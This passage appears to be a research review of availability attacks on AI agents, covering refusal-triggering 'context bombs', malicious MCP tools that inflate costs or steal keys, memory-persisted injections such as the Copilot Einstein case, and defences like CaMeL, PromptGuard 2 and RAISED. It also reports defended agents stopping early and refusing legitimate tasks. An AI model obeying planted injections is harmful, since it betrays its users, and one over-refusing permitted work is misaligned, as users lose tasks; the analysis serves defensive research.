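Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of the clean runs and in none of the others. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed at least one route still fell from 80% to 22%. Different subjects were effective against Western models and against Chinese models run by Chinese providers, so a defender can choose which models to target.

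Most texts that caused a refusal on their own did not cause one during an attack, when the agent had already read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore screened many candidates in a smaller simulation. Some of the most effective texts also used prompt injection techniques to attract the model's attention, so the subject matter alone did not always cause the refusals.

The experiment had no runs with an ordinary decoy, so it can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. An ordinary decoy probably would not have made Opus 4.8 fail every time. The company now offers context bombs in its product, so it has an interest in good results. Nobody appears to have repeated the test independently.

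In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) points out that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without them. Tracebit has not tested such models and accepts that attackers will adapt.

The company took the idea partly from malware, citing reports of malicious software packages that contain text written to make an AI security tool refuse to analyse them. These reports suggest that attackers already use refusals to disable safety checks in real attacks.

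A defender's own agents could also read a context bomb and stop. Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect only models the defender doesn't use, and putting them where a legitimate agent has little reason to look. But an attacker may well use the same model as the defender, and a text chosen this way wouldn't stop it. Tracebit's published results also don't show how often legitimate agents would stop.

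## How these attacks compare with prompt injection

Prompt injection is a method, while availability attacks are defined by their effect, so an attack can be both, as when attackers plant puzzles to slow down reasoning models. Most injections that researchers study aim at theft or takeover. The table compares those with degradation attacks and other availability attacks.

| | Injection for theft or takeover | Degradation attack | Other availability attacks |
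|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | a particular action or leak | an answer that stays untrusted | a refusal, vague answer, delay or high bill |
| Access needed | any text the agent reads | any untrusted text the agent reads | usually the same, sometimes a tool or the user's software |
| Instructions needed | yes | no | sometimes |
| What the user sees | often nothing unusual | a normal answer, then a blocked action | the refusal, vagueness or wait |
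| Worst harm | stolen data or money, damaged files | a task blocked when it matters | the same, plus the cost of wasted computation |
| Persistence | lasts if the agent saves the instruction | lasts if the software saves the answer with its label | lasts while the text stays in the collection |
| Defences that help | isolated planning, label checks, training, filters | a separate answer from trusted documents, endorsement | separate answers from each document, cost and time limits |

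An injection's effect on the user's task may differ from what the attacker intended. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, one of which is whether the attacker wants the user's task to fail. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor. An injection that redirects the report to the attacker is "task disrupting". One that sends it to both the attacker and the supervisor is "task preserving", because the supervisor still gets the report. But if a defence detects the second injection and stops the agent, the supervisor gets nothing, even though the attacker didn't intend to block the delivery.

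### Attackers who accept any failure

An attacker who uses prompt injection to steal something needs the agent to read the planted text, obey it, choose the right tool and fill in the right details. An attacker who only wants the task to fail can succeed in many more ways, so denial of service should be easier.

In *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built malicious tools for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside services. The attacker writes a tool's name and description so that the agent picks it over harmless tools, and also controls the text the tool returns. After each attempt, a language model reads the record of what the agent did, diagnoses any failure and suggests how to improve the tool.

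The researchers had four goals for the tools: to run up costs by making the agent call them repeatedly, to steal a password-like key from a local file, to add an entry to a configuration file, or to make the user's task fail. They optimised the tools on GLM-4.6, then tried them unchanged on four other models. In the table, cost is a multiple of the cost without an attack, and the other columns give attack success rates.

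| Model | Cost | Key stolen | Configuration altered | Task made to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 32.4× | 65.9% | 64.3% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.4× | 35.1% | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.1× | 18.9% | 23.7% | 48.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2.2× | 10.8% | 10.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0× | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

On every model, attacks succeeded more often at making the task fail than at theft or tampering. GPT-5 never revealed the key or altered the configuration, but the attacks doubled its costs and made 22% of its tasks fail. Some of this gap may come from the scoring. Another language model judged whether the malicious tool had caused a failure. The agents completed only 47% to 76% of tasks without an attack, so the judge may have wrongly attributed some ordinary failures to the tool. The tests also used 2025 models, and registering a tool takes more access than publishing a web page.

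The tools designed for denial of service were also harder to detect. Li and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, audit the tools. It flagged 26.3% of those built to steal the key and 32.5% of those built to alter the configuration, but only 16.7% of those that made tasks fail and 5.0% of those that ran up costs. The researchers had instructed it to look for data theft, hidden code execution, disguised system commands, destructive functions and excessive permissions. They did not mention wasted calls or failed tasks, which partly explains the low rates.

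### What the user notices, and for how long

Attackers often have to hide an injection, because a person who saw the instruction might recognise it. In one case that Chang and colleagues analyse, the attacker wrote the instruction in invisible characters inside an add-on that the user had installed and trusted. The article about New York's recount can stay visible because it looks like any other article.

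The outcome of an injection can also be hidden. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found that some successful injections leave no trace in the agent's final reply, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. A denial-of-service attack can't be hidden this way because it works only if the user loses something, though the user may mistake the loss for an ordinary failure.

Both kinds of attack can outlast the conversation. In one case, an attacker targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot hid an instruction in an ordinary document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as requested and asked whether the summary was helpful. When the user answered, Copilot saved the attacker's rule in its memory, where it affected later conversations. Chang and colleagues point out that a defence based on labels doesn't stop such a rule if it comes back from memory as trusted guidance.

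Saving the label with the data, as Costa and colleagues' software does, would close this gap but would also make the harm from a degradation attack last longer.

### When a blocked injection still costs the task

An attacked run can end in four ways, depending on whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker achieves their original goal.

| | Agent completes the task | Agent doesn't complete the task |
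|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal fails | the user loses nothing | the user loses the task |
| Attacker's goal succeeds | a breach the user may not notice | a breach and a lost task |

The attack success rate counts only the bottom row, so it leaves out blocked attacks that still stop the agent from completing the user's task. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the agent would be satisfied with either outcome in the right-hand column.

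Researchers rarely report the four results separately, but the usual measures put limits on them. Let A be the attack success rate, U_atk the utility under attack, and N the share of runs in which neither the user nor the attacker gets what they wanted. If the researchers score the user's task and the attacker's goal independently, then

1 − U_atk − A ≤ N ≤ 1 − max(U_atk, A)

The lower limit assumes that the user and the attacker never both succeed in the same run, and the upper limit assumes that they do so as often as possible.

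*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed for this calculation, from tests of defences on AgentDojo with Gemma-4-12B, a small open model. PromptGuard 2, a filter that checks untrusted text for injections, reduced the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also reduced utility under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%. The share of attacked runs in which neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted therefore rose from at most 36.0% to at least 41.0%.

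Benign utility, measured without an attack, was 84.5% with and without the filter, so the extra losses occurred only in attacked runs. They probably occurred because the filter withheld the tool result that contained the injection, along with the information the agent needed for the user's task.

Many defences are this coarse. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 41 defences in their survey could act on a passage or a single token, while 17 worked on a whole message or the whole context. If an email contains both an invoice and an injection, discarding the email stops the attack but also loses the invoice.

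If an attacker wants to disrupt such a system and can place an injection in a document the user needs, a clumsy injection that the filter always catches would work better than a convincing one. The injections in the Gemma experiment weren't written to trigger the filter, so an attacker who wrote them for that purpose could probably make more tasks fail.

### Telling the attacker's damage from the defence's

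Low utility under attack doesn't show that the attacker caused the loss, because some defences lose tasks when nobody is attacking. Let U₀ be the benign utility of the undefended agent and U that of the defended one. The total loss then has two parts:

U₀ − U_atk = (U₀ − U) + (U − U_atk)

The first bracket is the loss of usefulness caused by the defence alone, and the second is the loss caused by attacking the defended agent. The table applies this to the Gemma results on AgentDojo, with losses in percentage points.

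| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Lost to the defence | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Repeating the user's task after untrusted text | 83.5% | 64.4% | 34.1% | 1.0 | 19.1 |
| Marking untrusted text | 80.4% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 4.1 | 24.6 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 7.2 | 2.5 |
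| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 3.0 |

SecAlign++ trains the model to prefer the user's task over injected instructions. Unlike the filter, it is hardly affected by attacks, but it loses 7.2 points even without one. On AgentDyn, a test set in which tool results may contain legitimate instructions, it loses 16.1 points without an attack.

Dhouib and colleagues describe how such training can go wrong. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and finish the job without further help. The website sends a verification code, which the agent can read with one of its tools. The model without this training reads the code and changes the password, but the defended model stops and asks the user for the code. The researchers suggest that training penalises the model for following injected instructions in tool results but gives it little practice in following legitimate ones, so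 it learns to avoid both.

They warn that a model that stops early gives an attack fewer chances to work and so "reaches a low ASR while failing", where ASR is the attack success rate. An agent that refused every task would also show no loss to the attack, because it would complete no tasks even without one. A paper that reports only the loss to the attack can therefore mislead as badly as one that reports only the attack success rate.

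Stopping early can make a defence look efficient. Wang and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. The defended agent took 79% as long as the undefended one, but it saved time by refusing, and it completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when there was no attack.

The figures for CaMeL, a well-known defence, show why benign utility matters. In CaMeL, one model plans from the user's request, another processes untrusted data, and the software enforces a security policy on tool calls. Chang and colleagues tested it on 40 office tasks from AgentDojo. They had a language model rewrite each injection so that it stayed on the user's topic, acted only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an answer or tool call rather than adding a new action. These injections are more like distracting content than most,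 although they still contain instructions.

| Defence | Llama 3.3 70B, attack success | Llama 3.3 70B, utility under attack | GPT-4o mini, attack success | GPT-4o mini, utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 35% | 45% | 70% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 25% | 5% | 32.5% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 35% | 12.5% | 75% |

With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 5%, but the agent completed only 32.5% of the users' tasks. In at least 25 of the 40 runs, both the user's task and the attack failed, compared with at most 12 without a defence.

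The researchers don't report how many of these tasks CaMeL completes without an attack, so we can't tell whether the attacker denied service to its users. If CaMeL normally completes 35% of the tasks, the attack made almost no difference, but if it normally completes 70%, the attack reduced that number by more than half.

CaMeL probably fails many tasks even without an attack, because its plan depends only on the user's request. It therefore struggles with tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as following the instructions in a file. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences they assessed, including CaMeL, can't handle such tasks.

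The defence also seems to reduce utility more with some models than with others. Compared with no defence, CaMeL's utility under attack was 37.5 points lower with GPT-4o mini but only 10 points lower with Llama. Each figure comes from a single trial of 40 runs, so even the 32.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 48%.

PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions, lost far fewer tasks than CaMeL. With the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, PromptArmor reached 90% utility under attack, compared with 27.5% for CaMeL, though its attack success rate was higher, at 7.5% compared with 2.5%. But because PromptArmor looks for instructions, it would probably leave a false population figure in an article untouched.

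### One defence against both kinds of attack

Few experiments test the same defence against theft and denial. Li and colleagues used their malicious tools to test a defence modelled on FIDES against both. The defence treated text from outside tools as untrusted and local configuration files as confidential, and checked a policy before each later tool call. They ran the test on GLM-4.6, the model on which the attacks had been strongest.

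| Result of the attack | No defence | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost compared with a normal run | 32.4× | 9.0× |
| Average number of tool calls | 26.9 | 8.8 |
| Key stolen | 65.9% | 20.6% |
| Configuration altered | 64.3% | 22.9% |
| Task made to fail | 92.9% | 11.1% |

Label checks reduced denial more than theft or tampering, although one might expect them to do little against denial. They reduced the success of attacks that made the task fail by 88% and the extra cost by 75%, compared with reductions of 69% in the success of theft and 64% in that of tampering.

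This is probably because all four attacks depend on further tool calls. For example, a tool can run up costs by returning part of a result and suggesting that another call will provide the rest. A check before each call can interrupt this loop. A degradation attack needs no further call, and it does its harm when the check blocks the action the user wanted. This experiment therefore gives little reason to expect label checks to help against distracting content.

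The 11.1% includes only attacks in which the judge decided that the malicious tool had made the task fail. If the software refused a call that the user needed, the task could fail without being counted. Li and colleagues don't report how many tasks the defended agent completed, so the share of tasks that failed could be much higher.

Even with the defence, the attack multiplied the agent's costs by nine. A spending limit would cap the bill, but any task that reached the limit would end.

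### Why the right response differs

Wang and colleagues explain that the defences in their survey share one basic idea, which is to stop the agent from doing anything the user didn't intend. An agent that does nothing can't violate this rule, so most of these defences have nothing to detect when an attack merely stops the agent, and none of them protects availability.

A defence against injection can still improve availability, and RAISED does so because of how its designers defined success. Let c be everything an agent has read, c̃ the same text with an injection added, θ₀ the original model and θ the defended one. The goal is

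B_θ(c̃) ≡ B_θ₀(c)

where B is how the agent behaves from that point on, and ≡ means that the user and the attacker get what they want equally often. The defended agent should do as well with the injection as the original agent does without it. This requires the attack to fail, and it also requires the user's task to succeed as often as before.

To train the model, a frozen copy of it invents tasks, solves them with simulated tools and writes injections for some of the tool results. The software records the probabilities that the frozen copy gave each next token when there was no injection. It then trains a second copy to reproduce those probabilities, sometimes with the injection present, by minimising

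Σᵢ D_KL(qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ))

Here qᵢ is the recorded distribution at position i, and h′ᵢ is the preceding text with or without the injection. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second copy's distribution is from the recorded one. Many of the invented tasks require the model to follow legitimate guidance in a tool result, so that it doesn't learn to ignore all such guidance. On AgentDojo, this raised Gemma's utility under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%.

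Developers could in principle use the same method against distracting content, by adding the recount article to the search results and training the model to answer as though it weren't there. But the method works for injections because the model should always ignore them, while the right response to an unexpected claim depends on whether it is true. If New York really had published a recount, a model trained this way might keep giving the old figure. Dhouib and colleagues trained only on injections, so they didn't have to deal with this problem.

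### What a prevented breach is worth

Some designers accept losing some work to prevent breaches. Siddiqui and colleagues built this choice into their method, which leaves an answer untrusted whenever it can't find support for a better label. They don't argue that every system should do the same. The case for this choice is that a user can usually retry a blocked payment but can't take back a leaked password. The argument is weaker when a delay does lasting harm, such as when an agent fails to pass on an urgent medical result.

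The opposing view is that people switch off a defence that gets in their way, which leaves them with no protection. Wang and colleagues come close to this when they say that early refusals "render the agent unusable for complex tasks", and Costa and colleagues warn that constant requests for approval wear users down. Neither group measured whether users disable their defences, so this remains a plausible prediction.

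The Gemma results can at least show how serious a breach must be to justify a defence. Suppose that a breach does as much harm as losing r completed tasks, and that attackers target a share a of all runs. Compared with no defence, SecAlign++ loses 7.2 points of utility in ordinary runs, gains 10.8 points in attacked runs and lowers the attack success rate by 38.4 points. It is worth having if

38.4·a·r > 7.2·(1 − a) − 10.8·a

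A breach has to be as bad as losing about 18 tasks if attackers target one run in 100, or about 187 tasks if they target one in 1,000. A breach of an agent that can move money would easily be that bad in either case, but a breach of one that only looks up recipes might not be.

The frequency of attacks does not affect whether PromptGuard 2 is worth using, because the filter does not reduce utility in ordinary runs. In attacked runs, it lowers utility by 21.1 points and prevents 23.4 breaches per 100 runs, so it is worth using if a breach is at least as bad as losing 0.9 of a task.

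This calculation assumes that every attacker is trying to hijack the agent. When an attacker only wants to disrupt the agent, the filter prevents no breach and still causes the user's tasks to fail. If such attackers learn that the filter makes disruption easy, they may attack more often, and a filter that was worth having against hijackers could then do more harm than good.
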